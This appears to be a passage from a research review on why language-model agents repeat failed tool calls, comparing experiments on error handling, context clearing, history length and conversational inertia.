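The error messages were longer than "Call recorded.", so Gumaan repeated the measurement with a neutral observation padded to the same length. With padding, the copying term rose from 14.5 to 16.6 nats and the meaning term fell from 2.84 to 2.43 nats. Gumaan attributes most of the meaning term to length, but by these figures length explains only a small part of it.

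Some tools quote the failed call in the error message, which puts a second copy of it in the context. This made a repeat 1.3 nats more likely in SmolLM2-135M but had no clear effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The largest changes came from removing the call's text. For the contact search, the harness would replace the call with a note that attempt 1 at `find_contact` had failed because of an unrecognised argument name. The harness can write such notes from the type of error, without calling a model. Across all six models, the notes removed 76% of the effect and reduced verbatim greedy repeats to between 0% and 2%. A bare note that the attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the text, not from the diagnosis. The agent may still need the diagnosis to write a correct call.

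### Letting the agent make its own mistakes

In these tests the models only assigned probabilities to calls that Gumaan had written. He also had one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, generate its own calls on 24 tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. The table shows its results under different treatments of failed calls. "Stuck" runs are those that used all their steps and repeated an action.

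| Treatment of failed calls | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Stuck runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Keep them and add "do not repeat" | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Delete the failed step | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Replace it with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keep it, but ban failed calls | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Use both a description and a ban | 7% | 4% | 33% |

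Deleting the failed step led to by far the most repetition. The 80% is close to the highest possible value, because the first failure in a run can't be a repeat. If a run has one successful step and then five identical failures, only four of the five failures count as repeats. When failed steps were deleted, an agent that had failed once almost always made the same call until it ran out of steps.

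Deleting the failed step restores the context that led to the call, and greedy decoding then writes the same call again. This may seem to conflict with the earlier test, in which greedy decoding never produced the failed call from the context before the attempt. But Gumaan had chosen those mistakes, and the model would not have made them. In the free runs the mistakes were the model's own, and the earlier context was the one that had led to them. (Deleting successful steps can cause repetition for a different reason, because the agent loses the record that it has done the work.)

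The harness can ban failed calls during decoding. It stores each failed call as a sequence of tokens, and whenever the model has written all but the last token of one, the harness sets the probability of that last token to zero. It can't block the first token because the corrected call often begins the same way. The ban reduced exact repeats from 31% to 8%, a clear difference even with only 24 tasks.

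But by the time the ban takes effect, the model has written nearly the whole call again. In one task, an agent that had to save a converted distance to a file made the same faulty `write_file` call five times with the standard history. With the ban, it wrote the same call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Gumaan also counted repeats that differ only in spacing or in the order of arguments, and found no more of them than exact repeats. But neither count includes calls with an added argument, so the ban probably changed the agent's choices less than the 8% suggests.

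Neither the ban nor the description helped the agent solve more tasks. It solved 10 with the standard history, 10 with the ban and 8 with the description. About 18% of its actions were sentences where the harness expected a call, and rewriting the record of a failure doesn't fix that. The instruction not to repeat failed calls raised the number solved to 14 without clearly reducing repetition. Gumaan doesn't explain why, and four extra tasks from one small model are weak evidence for using the instruction elsewhere.

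The preprint is inconsistent about two of these results. In a passage comparing the two experiments, Gumaan writes that the description raised task success and that the instruction increased exact repetition. His results table, which is the source of the figures above, shows the opposite in both cases.

### Do larger models do this too?

Gumaan ran everything on a laptop without a graphics processor, so his largest model has only 1.7 billion parameters. Within the SmolLM2 family, the effect shrank with size from 23.9 to 13.9 nats per call. The decrease came from the copying term, so the larger models copied less but were no better at responding to the error. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan rejects the 38 billion figure as a prediction.

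In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the errors in the test were temporary, such as a server being briefly unavailable, and the right response to these was to repeat the call. Of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, five repeated it in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. These five evidently had no strong general tendency to repeat a call that had just failed. We can't tell from these figures whether the corrective gain was negative, because that would require knowing the probability of each call before the attempt.

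Woo and colleagues also compared two ways of presenting the failure. The harness either replaced the failed call and its error with a note, or kept both and added the same note in a new user message. The note gave the tool's name and arguments as well as the error, so it contained much of the text that Gumaan's descriptions leave out. In tests where the right response to some errors is to stop and tell the user, Llama models showed what the researchers call a severe stopping failure when the note replaced the call, but not when the harness kept the call. Averaged over all models, keeping the call was no worse than replacing it, though some models did better with the replacement. Gumaan's advice to remove the text of a failed call may therefore not suit larger models.

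Larger models sometimes repeat failed calls. According to *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Google's Gemini-3-Flash often repeated a call with the same arguments after an error or an empty result. When it planned one step at a time, it repeated at least one call in 30% to 45% of tasks across two sets of questions. When it planned further ahead, it did so in 1.9% of tasks on one set and 5.9% on the other. These figures include repeats of successful calls, and the comparison doesn't show whether copying caused the repetition.

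### Should an agent clear its context before retrying?

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends always clearing the failed attempt from the context before a retry, which is the treatment that did worst in Gumaan's runs. The recommendation comes from a mathematical model. An attempt consists of T tool calls, all of which have to succeed. Each call fails with probability ε₀ in a clean context and with a higher probability ε₁ if the context contains a failed attempt. The probability that a whole attempt succeeds is then p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ in a clean context and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ in a contaminated one. The chance of success within K attempts is

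- 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹ if the failed attempts stay in the context
- 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ if the harness clears them

Clearing is always better in this model because p₁ is assumed to be smaller than p₀, so the recommendation is only as reliable as that assumption.

The evidence for it is two numbers from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*. Verdent sells a coding agent, which solved 76.1% of 500 real software issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt at every issue had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would solve 98.6%. Yang attributes the shortfall to contamination and calculates that p₁, the chance of success after a failed attempt, is 0.113. With eight calls per attempt, each call would be about seven times as likely to fail after a failed attempt as in a first attempt.

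Yang's model was bound to match Verdent's figures exactly, because it has two success probabilities to adjust and only two figures to match. Verdent reports that the three attempts were consecutive but doesn't say whether they shared a context. Differences in difficulty between issues explain the figures just as well. If 18.8% of the issues were beyond the agent and it had a 93.7% chance of solving each of the others on every attempt, it would solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, without any contamination. Yang reports similar shortfalls for two agents whose retries started afresh. One of them solved 49.5% of issues within five attempts, where independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. He attributes this to difficulty, which could also explain Verdent's figures.

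### How sampling changes the answer

Yang also assumes that every retry from a clean context is an independent draw, which isn't true with greedy decoding. If the environment is also unchanged, the retry reproduces the first attempt exactly, so K attempts succeed no more often than one. Keeping the failed attempt would then be better as long as p₁ is above zero, because it changes the context.

When an agent samples its calls, retrying without the failed call in its context can produce a different call. Suppose an agent has three possible calls, and in the original context the call that fails has a probability of 50%, the correct call 30% and another call 20%. Suppose keeping the failed call in the context raises its probability to 80% and reduces the other two proportionally, to 12% and 8%. The table treats each call as a single token to keep the arithmetic simple.

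| Temperature | Chance of a repeat if the failure stays | Chance of a repeat if the harness deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 66% |
| 0.2 | nearly 100% | 92% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 1, deleting the failure helps considerably, as Yang predicts. The advantage shrinks as the temperature falls and disappears with greedy decoding. If keeping the failure had made the correct call the most probable one, deleting it would have hurt under greedy decoding, as it did in Gumaan's runs. So both results can be right. Gumaan limits his finding to greedy decoding and agrees that sampling would supply the missing variation, though he expects a weaker version of the problem at low temperatures.

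Even with sampling, deleting the record of a failed call helps only if that record makes a repeat more likely. If the error lowers the probability of a repeat from 50% to 30%, deleting the record raises it back to 50%.

Some evidence suggests that agents repeat themselves more at lower temperatures. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) studies agents built on diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. Repetition was higher at the lower temperature in 21 of 24 comparisons. But sampling can't do much to prevent repetition when the original context already makes the failing call very probable.

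Tests that retry the whole task with newer and larger models don't show that clearing the context generally helps. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini on real bugs in Python projects at a temperature of 1. The researchers retried each of its 181 failed attempts with a clean context and again with a shortened transcript of the failure, restoring the original files before each retry. The clean retries fixed 29.8% of the failures, compared with 39.2% for those with the transcript. The difference was not statistically significant, but it goes against Yang's prediction. With the larger gpt-5.4, the transcript was ahead by a similar margin, but that estimate was even less certain.

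The transcript seems to have helped mainly by stopping the agent from giving up early. gpt-5.4-mini left the code unchanged in 30.9% of retries without the transcript and 13.8% with it. The transcript may also have encouraged narrow fixes. Among retries that passed the tests for the bug, 11 of 71 with the transcript and 3 of 54 without it failed other tests that the official fix passes. Of the 181 failures, 63 stayed unsolved under every kind of retry Ye and colleagues tried, while 17 were solved under all of them. The alternative explanation of Verdent's figures requires such large differences in difficulty.

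Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, got a result closer to Yang's. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm and gave it up to five retries on each of 252 failures. The model solved 68.3% of them when it wrote a new program without seeing the old one, and 85.3% when the prompt also contained short written guidance about the failure. It solved only 21.4% when it had that guidance but also saw its failed program and had to edit it. In earlier runs, edited programs had differed less from the failed ones than newly written programs did. However, the request to edit may itself have kept the model close to its old program, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of seeing the program.

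The guidance didn't have to match the mistake, since the model still solved 86.1% with guidance for a different kind of failure on the same task. This fits Gumaan's finding that the diagnosis contributed little to reducing repetition, although here the guidance clearly helped the model succeed. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) reports that a fresh context changed how coding agents failed but did not raise their success, in a small comparison with 20 attempts per condition. None of these retry experiments counted repeated calls, so they test Yang's claim about success more directly than Gumaan's claim about repetition.

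### When worse observations reduce repetition

If a failed action changes nothing, an agent can get stuck because it keeps seeing the same situation. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) found that false observations could interrupt this cycle. They used a Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts that block one another. The agent has 20 steps to work out the hidden dependencies and free one particular part.

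In a first experiment, OpenAI's o1 controlled a real robot arm. It solved the puzzle in 80% of trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of each part's position. It reached that level after 11 steps with ordinary colour images and after 15 with the exact description, even though it misread the results of its actions far more often when using images. With ten trials per condition, the difference in speed could be due to chance.

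The researchers then ran a simulation in which a GPT-4o agent was told the opposite of the true result with a set probability. The agent succeeded in 23.3% of trials when all the reports were accurate. Its success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that when 40% of the reports were false, and fell again when more were false. The researchers also looked for action loops, defined as any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when the reports were accurate, and this share was about 26% lower when 40% of the reports were false.

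Gumaan cites the result as independent evidence that observations can do harm, but it doesn't point to the same mechanism. The false reports changed the situation the agent saw but left the text of its earlier actions in the context, where the model could still copy it. When the agent tried to move a blocked part, an accurate report showed that nothing had happened, and the same choice could look right again, whereas a false report made the situation look different. In Gumaan's much smaller models, changing the error message had almost no effect on repetition, so GPT-4o may rely more on its observations and less on the text of its past actions than those models do.

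The link between fewer loops and more success is only a correlation, and the length of the trials may explain part of it. With four parts to move, there are only 64 possible sequences of three actions. A full trial contains 18 such sequences, so even an agent that moved parts at random would usually repeat one. An agent that solves the puzzle early has less time to repeat a sequence. More success would then produce fewer loops, even if the noise had helped for some other reason. Zenkri and Brock suggest that the noise disrupted the loops without improving the agent's reasoning, and they note that the models they tested are no longer current.

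## Is it the length of the history or its content that matters?

As a run goes on, an agent's history gets longer, it contains more of the agent's own text, and the agent's turns often become more alike. Any of these three changes could therefore explain a rise in repetition late in a run. If length is the cause, shortening the observations should help. If the agent's own text is the cause, a harness could keep the observations and shorten the agent's turns. If similarity between turns is the cause, removing duplicate calls should be enough.

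The length of the context, the agent's share of it, and the similarity between turns don't grow at the same rate. Suppose the instructions take up 10,000 tokens, and each step adds an action of 100 tokens and an observation of 500. After 10 steps, the agent has written 1,000 of 16,000 tokens, or 6%. After 100 steps, it has written 10,000 of 70,000, or 14%. Its share can never exceed one sixth, but the length keeps growing by 600 tokens per step. If repetition kept rising long after step 100, the agent's share would be an unlikely cause. How similar the turns become depends on the task. An experiment can isolate each property by changing it while holding the other two fixed.

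| Property | What the experimenter changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Adds unrelated text that the agent didn't write | The agent's turns and the observations it needs |
| Authorship | Moves the agent's earlier turns, word for word, into a log supplied by the user | The text and its length |
| Sameness | Replaces repeats of one call with different calls of equal length | The length and the number of agent turns |

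Studies of this question should measure how often the agent repeats itself, but most measure how often it succeeds. *Feedback That Backfires* comes closest to testing whether an agent repeats a call because that same call is in its history. Replacing the failed call with a different wrong call made a repeat far less likely in two small models.

### Longer contexts for the same task

The cleanest evidence on length comes from tests outside agent settings. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and inserted unrelated essays between the information needed and the question. Separately, they asked the models to recite that information and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. When they extended 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B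 recited 970 of them perfectly, as many as in the short versions, but its accuracy in answering the problems dropped by 24.2%.

Accuracy also fell when the filler consisted only of spaces, and even when the researchers blocked the model's attention to the filler, so that it only added distance between the information and the question. The effect was uneven, with Claude 3.5 losing 67.6 percentage points on the multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens of spaces and Gemini gaining 6.2 points on school mathematics at the same length. In one example with 25,000 spaces, the model correctly wrote that x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, then declined to work out x2 + 46 on the grounds that it didn't have the value of x2. An agent might likewise quote an earlier result from its history but not use it when choosing an action. The test problems involve no actions, though, so they can't show whether length makes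 an agent repeat itself.

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested how length affects agents. It used 15 office-style tasks, such as compiling a student's exam dates from emails and course pages, and varied the amount of information in the environment while keeping the instructions the same. This amount, measured in tokens of tool output an agent would have to read, ranged from 8,000 to 256,000 across seven lengths, with 75 test cases at each.

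| Model | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | At 64,000 | At 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 36.0% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 25.3% | 2.7% |

The other three models followed the same pattern. But a larger environment also means more work and more chances for a mistake, so the decline isn't due to length alone.

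Zeng and colleagues measured success and counted tool calls, but did not count repeated calls separately. For most models, the number of calls stopped growing once the environment passed 96,000 tokens, even though there was more left to read. One agent, which had to find all the products in a shop that met certain criteria, fetched the first 100 of more than 200, found no match and stopped. It took too few actions instead of looping. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 called tools more often than the others, which Zeng and colleagues attribute largely to their smaller context windows. When the text no longer fitted, the harness cut off the oldest part, and the agents had to repeat calls to recover what they had lost, so those repeats would come from a missing record rather than from copying earlier actions.

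Accuracy rose in all four models tested when they could write programs that processed tool results and returned only the final output. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 improved from 38.7% to 49.3%. The programs kept long observations out of the context, but they can also work through every page of results reliably, so the shorter context may not explain the whole gain. Deleting half of the old tool calls and their outputs whenever the context grew too long raised GPT-5.2's accuracy only to 40.0%, or one more success in 75.

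### A history of unrelated tasks

In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted loops. They split each of 56 web tasks into two parts, the second of which depended on the first. For example, an agent might look for hotels near an airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached a set length between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. They also moved the browser to the page where the last of these tasks had ended.

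Without the inserted records, the agents succeeded in 40% to 50% of tasks. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7%, and the rate for o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. Across all context lengths, 44% of GPT-4.1's runs were stuck in a loop when they reached the step limit, as were 43% of o4-mini's, 21% of Llama 4's and 17% of Claude 3.7's. The agents looped even though their instructions prohibited repeating the previous step's action and included advice on getting out of loops.

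Chung and colleagues report that the breakdown of errors showed no clear trend with context length. Loops could still have become more common as the context grew, because more runs failed. Loops made up about half of GPT-4.1's failures overall. If they made up half at every length, the share of all runs that looped would have risen from about 29% without the inserted records to about 50% at 150,000 tokens.

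The inserted text also consisted of thoughts, actions and reflections in the same format as the agent's own, so as the history grew longer, a larger share of it looked like the agent's own work. Agents that lost track of their task usually carried on with the last inserted task. In one case, an agent that should have been looking for a map of a theme park kept searching for restaurants. The page open in the browser may also have encouraged this. Separating length from content would require a version of the experiment with encyclopedia articles in place of the unrelated tasks and the browser on a neutral page.

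### Breakdowns after the window is full

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) found no clear correlation between when an agent failed and when its context window filled, and they suggest that memory limits didn't cause the failures. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. It could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but had tools for keeping notes. Every model had runs that went wrong, through misread delivery dates, forgotten orders or "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered.

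The result counts against the simple explanation that agents fail because their context window is full. Most runs used about 25 million tokens. If the model wrote about half of the 2,000 messages, it read about 25,000 tokens for each one it wrote, so the window must have been nearly full for most of the run. Yet sales stopped at very different times, on average 82% of the way through a run for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Because the context's length had stopped changing, it can't explain why an agent failed when it did.

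The Vending-Bench result is weaker evidence against memory limits in general. Once the window is full, it keeps dropping old turns, so the agent can lose the record of an order at any point. The content that remains also changes. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, could not stock the machine, and wrote increasingly desperate emails about a system failure. Each email added more text about the imagined crisis. With five runs per model and a 30,000-token limit, the experiment also provides little evidence about agents with much longer contexts, such as the one playing Pokémon. Vending-Bench 2, a successor that *AutoVend* (2026) mentions, extends the simulation to a full year.

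### Removing the assistant's earlier turns

Experiments on chat come closer to testing the effect of a model's own text. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds and had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer the user's messages when given different versions of the history. Another model, GPT-5, compared the answers with those based on the full history.

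- With one-sentence summaries of the assistant's replies, or with only the latest exchange, quality was about as good as with the full history in three of the four models.
- With the user's messages but none of the replies, quality was comparable in only one model, though the loss was modest.
- With no history at all, the answers were clearly worse in every model.

The reduced histories used about one-eighth as much context. The researchers counted results as "about as good" even when there was a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals, so small losses were possible. Summaries also shortened the answers by about 25%, partly because the models rehashed their earlier replies less. The experiment had no more direct measure of repetition.

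The researchers classified 36.4% of the users' messages as self-contained requests, which a model can answer with little or no history. An agent usually gets one request at the start and then has to work out from its history what remains to be done, so deleting its turns is riskier. The replies in the main test came from the original conversations, not from the models under test, so the results concern text in the assistant's position, whoever wrote it. When the researchers used the models' own replies instead, answers without those replies in the history were often comparable to answers with them.

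Huang and colleagues also looked for context pollution, their term for errors and habits that carry over from earlier replies. In one case, a user who had received code for plotting data with UMAP asked for t-SNE instead, and the model wrongly kept a UMAP setting. A model acting as judge found pollution in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%). For the 96 cases in the three most common categories, the researchers replaced all earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new answers. The judge found no pollution in the new answers.

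This shows that length alone doesn't produce these particular errors, but the result was almost certain in advance, because a model can't carry over a wrong setting from a history that doesn't contain it. The researchers also retested only the flagged cases, and some of those errors would probably have disappeared on a second attempt even with the original history. A long context might still make a model more likely to carry over errors that its history does contain.

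### Altering one turn at a time

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, controlled for length more convincingly. Their tasks reveal an instruction piece by piece over several messages. After each conversation ended, the researchers replayed the user's messages but replaced every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations and five models, the final answer's score rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

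A test on a subset of 264 conversations compared this short replacement with one that repeated the word until it was as long as the original reply. The two versions raised the score by almost the same amount, 0.069 and 0.068. The benefit therefore appears to have come from removing the replies' content rather than from shortening the history, although the confidence interval for the difference (−0.039 to 0.035) allows for a modest effect of length.

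The replacement histories were also extremely uniform. A model that copied its most common turn would have replied "Acknowledged" and scored zero, yet scores rose on average. For these models, the user's request evidently outweighed any tendency to copy identical earlier turns. That tendency may be stronger when an agent has repeated a call, because a repeated call is usually a plausible next action, whereas "Acknowledged" is a poor answer to a programming problem.

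Removing the replies had large effects in both directions that don't show in the average. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls and lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful code.

The researchers chose 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time with neutral text to find out which replies mattered. On average, 31.5% of the replacements improved the result, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% made it worse. Replacing a recent reply was no more likely to help than replacing an old one.

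These figures understate how often an earlier reply was useful. In 157 of the 237 conversations, the answer was wrong and already scored 0, so no replacement could make it worse. All the harmful replacements must therefore have been in the other 80, where they would make up about 32% of replacements. Chance also affected the results, since only 43 of the 60 large-effect replacements that Li and colleagues reran had the same kind of effect in all three runs. The researchers did not count repetition, and they tested conversations, not agent runs with real tools. Still, if a third of a model's earlier replies can be worth keeping even in conversations that went badly, deleting all of an agent's past actions is a crude way to reduce repetition, because it can remove useful actions too.

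### Recognizing duplicates, processing items and keeping count

An agent may repeat a call because it fails to recognize that it has already made the same one. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured how well Qwen3-8B recognizes repeats in a task of 400 very simple steps. At each step, the model receives a record with a short code and two whole numbers. It must write down how many records it has processed, copy the code in capitals and add the numbers. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stay in its context. Serval ran the task 20 times, without a thinking mode and with greedy decoding, and repeated the experiment on a second machine.

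The counter was right in all 8,000 steps. Errors in copying the code or adding the numbers stayed rare, at roughly 0.4% to 0.5% per step, but duplicate recognition got worse. In runs with no earlier duplicate-recognition error, the chance of making one rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

When the earlier record was 5 or 40 steps back, the model was no worse at recognizing duplicates in the second half, although the context was much longer by then. It missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The additional misses came from duplicates of more distant records, which could only occur later. The model missed 20 of 80 duplicates at a distance of 150 steps and, oddly, only 8 of 80 at 300. False alarms also rose, from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740.

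An agent that misses a duplicate could repeat a call, and one that sees a duplicate where there is none could skip necessary work. A long history could therefore cause both repetition and the premature stopping seen in LOCA-bench. Larger models were much less prone to these errors. After step 173, the chance of a first error was 1.3% per step for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.05% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

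Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text and fake codes before each new record. It affected the three abilities differently.

- The counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines.
- Copying and adding showed no clear change, although the data could hide an increase of up to 62%.
- Duplicate recognition showed no clear change either, but a doubling of errors remains possible.

Length can't explain why the counter failed. At step 100, the block made the context only about 14% longer, and the undisturbed runs later grew well past that length without a counter error. In a further test, Serval changed the model's count in the history by 10, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. The counter depended on what the model had written before, much as an agent's next action may. When an exact reminder of the count preceded every record, the counter never failed in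 20 runs of 200 steps, even with the irrelevant block in place. With neutral text of the same length instead of the reminder, it failed in 19 of 20 runs.

Extra text can help one ability and harm another. Listing the codes already seen reduced errors in recognizing duplicates by about three quarters, but the counter then failed in every run. These results come from one artificial task and one family of models, and Serval didn't test agents that choose their own actions.

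### Why poor retrieval can look like copying

Suppose an agent runs the same search twice, with the first search 80,000 tokens back in its history. The transcript doesn't show whether the agent copied the old call or failed to retrieve the record of it and chose the same search again as if it had never searched.

The earlier example of an induction head suggests why a longer history could shift the balance from copying to poor retrieval. In that example, one matching position among 100,000 others got 18% of the head's attention. It would get 69% among 10,000 others and only 2% among a million. Ten matches among a million would get 18% again, because the share depends only on the ratio of matching positions to others. Real heads may behave less simply, but in this example adding unrelated text weakens copying, and it would equally weaken a head that looks up what the earlier search returned.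 Copying keeps its strength only if identical calls accumulate as fast as the rest of the history.

In Chung and colleagues' tests of web agents, GPT-4.1 failed to return to the website of its original task in 72% of runs. Agents that failed in this way usually continued the latest inserted task, perhaps because they were imitating the recent steps, or perhaps because they did not find the original task and had little other information to act on. Adding a separate step in which the model wrote a task-relevant summary into its context modestly improved the success of three of the four models at 150,000 tokens. Because the summary made the context longer, the improvement suggests that retrieval was at least part of the problem.

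For repeated calls, three tests made just before the repeat could separate the two explanations.

| Test | If the agent is copying | If the agent can't retrieve the record |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the old call and its result with filler of equal length | Repeats become rarer | Little changes |
| Restate the result just before the next action, without the text of the call | Little changes | Repeats become rarer |
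| Compare the call's probability with its value before the agent first made it | It can be higher | It should be no higher |

The last comparison is useful because a record can't make the call more likely than it originally was if the model can't retrieve that record. Unrelated changes to the context since the original call can still alter the probability, so the experimenter would need to add the same later text to both contexts.

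A simpler but less reliable test is to ask the model whether it has already made the call and what the result was. A wrong answer suggests poor retrieval, but a right answer doesn't prove that the agent was copying, because the question prompts the model to look for the record. The models Du and colleagues tested also often recited information perfectly and then failed to use it. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction in their work on loops, asking whether an agent uses the history it has kept as well as what the harness should keep.

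## When does clearing old turns reduce repetition?

A harness that clears old turns removes text the agent might copy, but also the record of what the agent has already tried. Most of the evidence that the benefit can outweigh the loss comes from *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Wan and colleagues note that language models are good at few-shot learning, which means following worked examples in a prompt. An agent's own earlier turns are the closest thing to worked examples in its context, so the model imitates them even though nobody has checked their quality. Wan and colleagues call this conversational inertia.

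### Diagonal attention

Their evidence from inside the model is a pattern they call diagonal attention, in which the i-th token of a new response attends to roughly the i-th token of each earlier response. In a grid of attention weights with the new response along one side and an earlier one along the other, the high weights form a diagonal line.

Wan and colleagues measured attention by running the model once over a transcript and averaging the final layer's attention weights over all heads. They then added up each new token's attention weight on the system instructions, on the environment's messages and on the earlier responses. Diagonal attention is the weight on tokens in earlier responses that lie within five places of the matching position. As the history grew, the share of attention on earlier responses rose steadily and the share on the system instructions fell, while the share on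 the environment's messages stayed about level.

An induction head that copied an earlier response word for word would produce such a diagonal, but so would a head that only tracks the format, for instance by attending to where earlier responses switched from reasoning to an action. In the maze task that Wan and colleagues use as an illustration, the diagonal was strong even though the responses varied. Averaging over heads also hides whether a few copying heads or many unrelated ones produce the pattern.

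The size of the effect is also hard to judge. In Qwen3-8B, the diagonal band received about 2% of all attention and 23% of the attention on earlier responses. If responses were 48 tokens long, a band of eleven tokens would get 23% even if attention were spread evenly. Wan and colleagues did not test whether blocking the diagonal attention made the agent repeat itself less, and they say they have not established that this attention is a cause of the repetition.

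### Four policies for the history

Wan and colleagues compare four ways of managing an agent's history. The agent can keep every turn, or keep only a sliding window of the last W turns. It can also let the history grow to H turns and then clear all but the last L, which they call clipping. The fourth method is clipping plus a model-written summary of the cleared context. The table shows which earlier turns an agent sees in a ten-turn run with W = 3, H = 6 and L = 1.

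| Turn the agent is writing | Keep everything | Sliding window | Clip | Clip and summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1–4 | 2–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| 6 | 1–5 | 3–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| 7 | 1–6 | 4–6 | 6 | Summary, 6 |
| 8 | 1–7 | 5–7 | 6–7 | Summary, 6–7 |
| 9 | 1–8 | 6–8 | 6–8 | Summary, 6–8 |
| 10 | 1–9 | 7–9 | 6–9 | Summary, 6–9 |

The sliding window always keeps the agent's most recent turns, so the agent can still imitate any habits in them. Clipping leaves a single old turn at turn 7, so the agent briefly has almost nothing to imitate. Clipping also requires less computation than the window, because the provider can reuse earlier computation between clearings. In the tests, the model processed its context two to seven times faster with clipping.

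The main comparison was between a window of six turns and clipping from twelve turns to one. A clipped history contains between one and eleven turns, averaging six, so the two policies differ in how the history varies over time but not in its average length.

### Scores in eight environments

Wan and colleagues tested three models on eight tasks: a maze, household tasks in ALFWorld, shopping in WebShop, Minecraft-style crafting in TextCraft, Frozen Lake, Hangman, the number puzzle 2048, and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. They sampled from all models at a temperature of 0.8, partly to avoid loops caused by greedy decoding, so their baseline is less repetitive than it might have been. The table gives average scores out of 100.

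| Model | Keep everything | Sliding window | Clip | Clip and summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without thinking | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, the 4-point gap between the window and clipping is well outside the noise, since each average has a standard error of about 0.6. For Llama, the gap is only 0.6 points. GPT-4o-mini gained 5.1 points, but about two thirds of that came from TextCraft, where its score rose from 55.0 to 81.8.

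In five of the eight tasks, the latest observation shows most or all of what the agent needs. In the maze, for example, it gives the agent's position and the adjacent walls, and in Hangman it lists the letters already guessed. Clearing old turns removes little that the agent needs in such tasks. The same is true of the running-sum task, where Sinha and colleagues found that a smaller window improved accuracy. In ALFWorld, however, an agent has to remember which cupboards it has searched, and GPT-4o-mini did better with the full history (62.0) than with the window (52.5) or clipping (54.5). It also did best with the full history in WebShop. Qwen3-8B did worse with the full history in both tasks, so whether clearing old turns helps depends on the model as well as the task.

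Clearing too much also lowered performance. Qwen3-8B averaged 62.2 when it could see only one earlier turn at any time, compared with 68.9 when its context was clipped from twelve turns to one. It averaged 60.7 with a constant window of eleven turns and 62.1 with clipping from twelve turns to six.

These results fit the idea that occasionally clearing almost all of the history interrupts the agent's habit of repeating itself. They also fit a simpler explanation, that a clipped history sometimes reaches back eleven turns and a six-turn window never does. Wan and colleagues use the second explanation in a closer study of ALFWorld, in which they ran 50 tasks 16 times each under both policies. Clipping raised the success rate by at least 10 percentage points on 21 tasks and lowered it by more than 10 on five. They attribute the gains to the agent's longer memory of items it had already inspected,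 and the losses to stronger inertia under clipping. In one task where clipping did worse, the agent concluded that the problem had no solution and repeated an "exit" action until the harness cleared its history.

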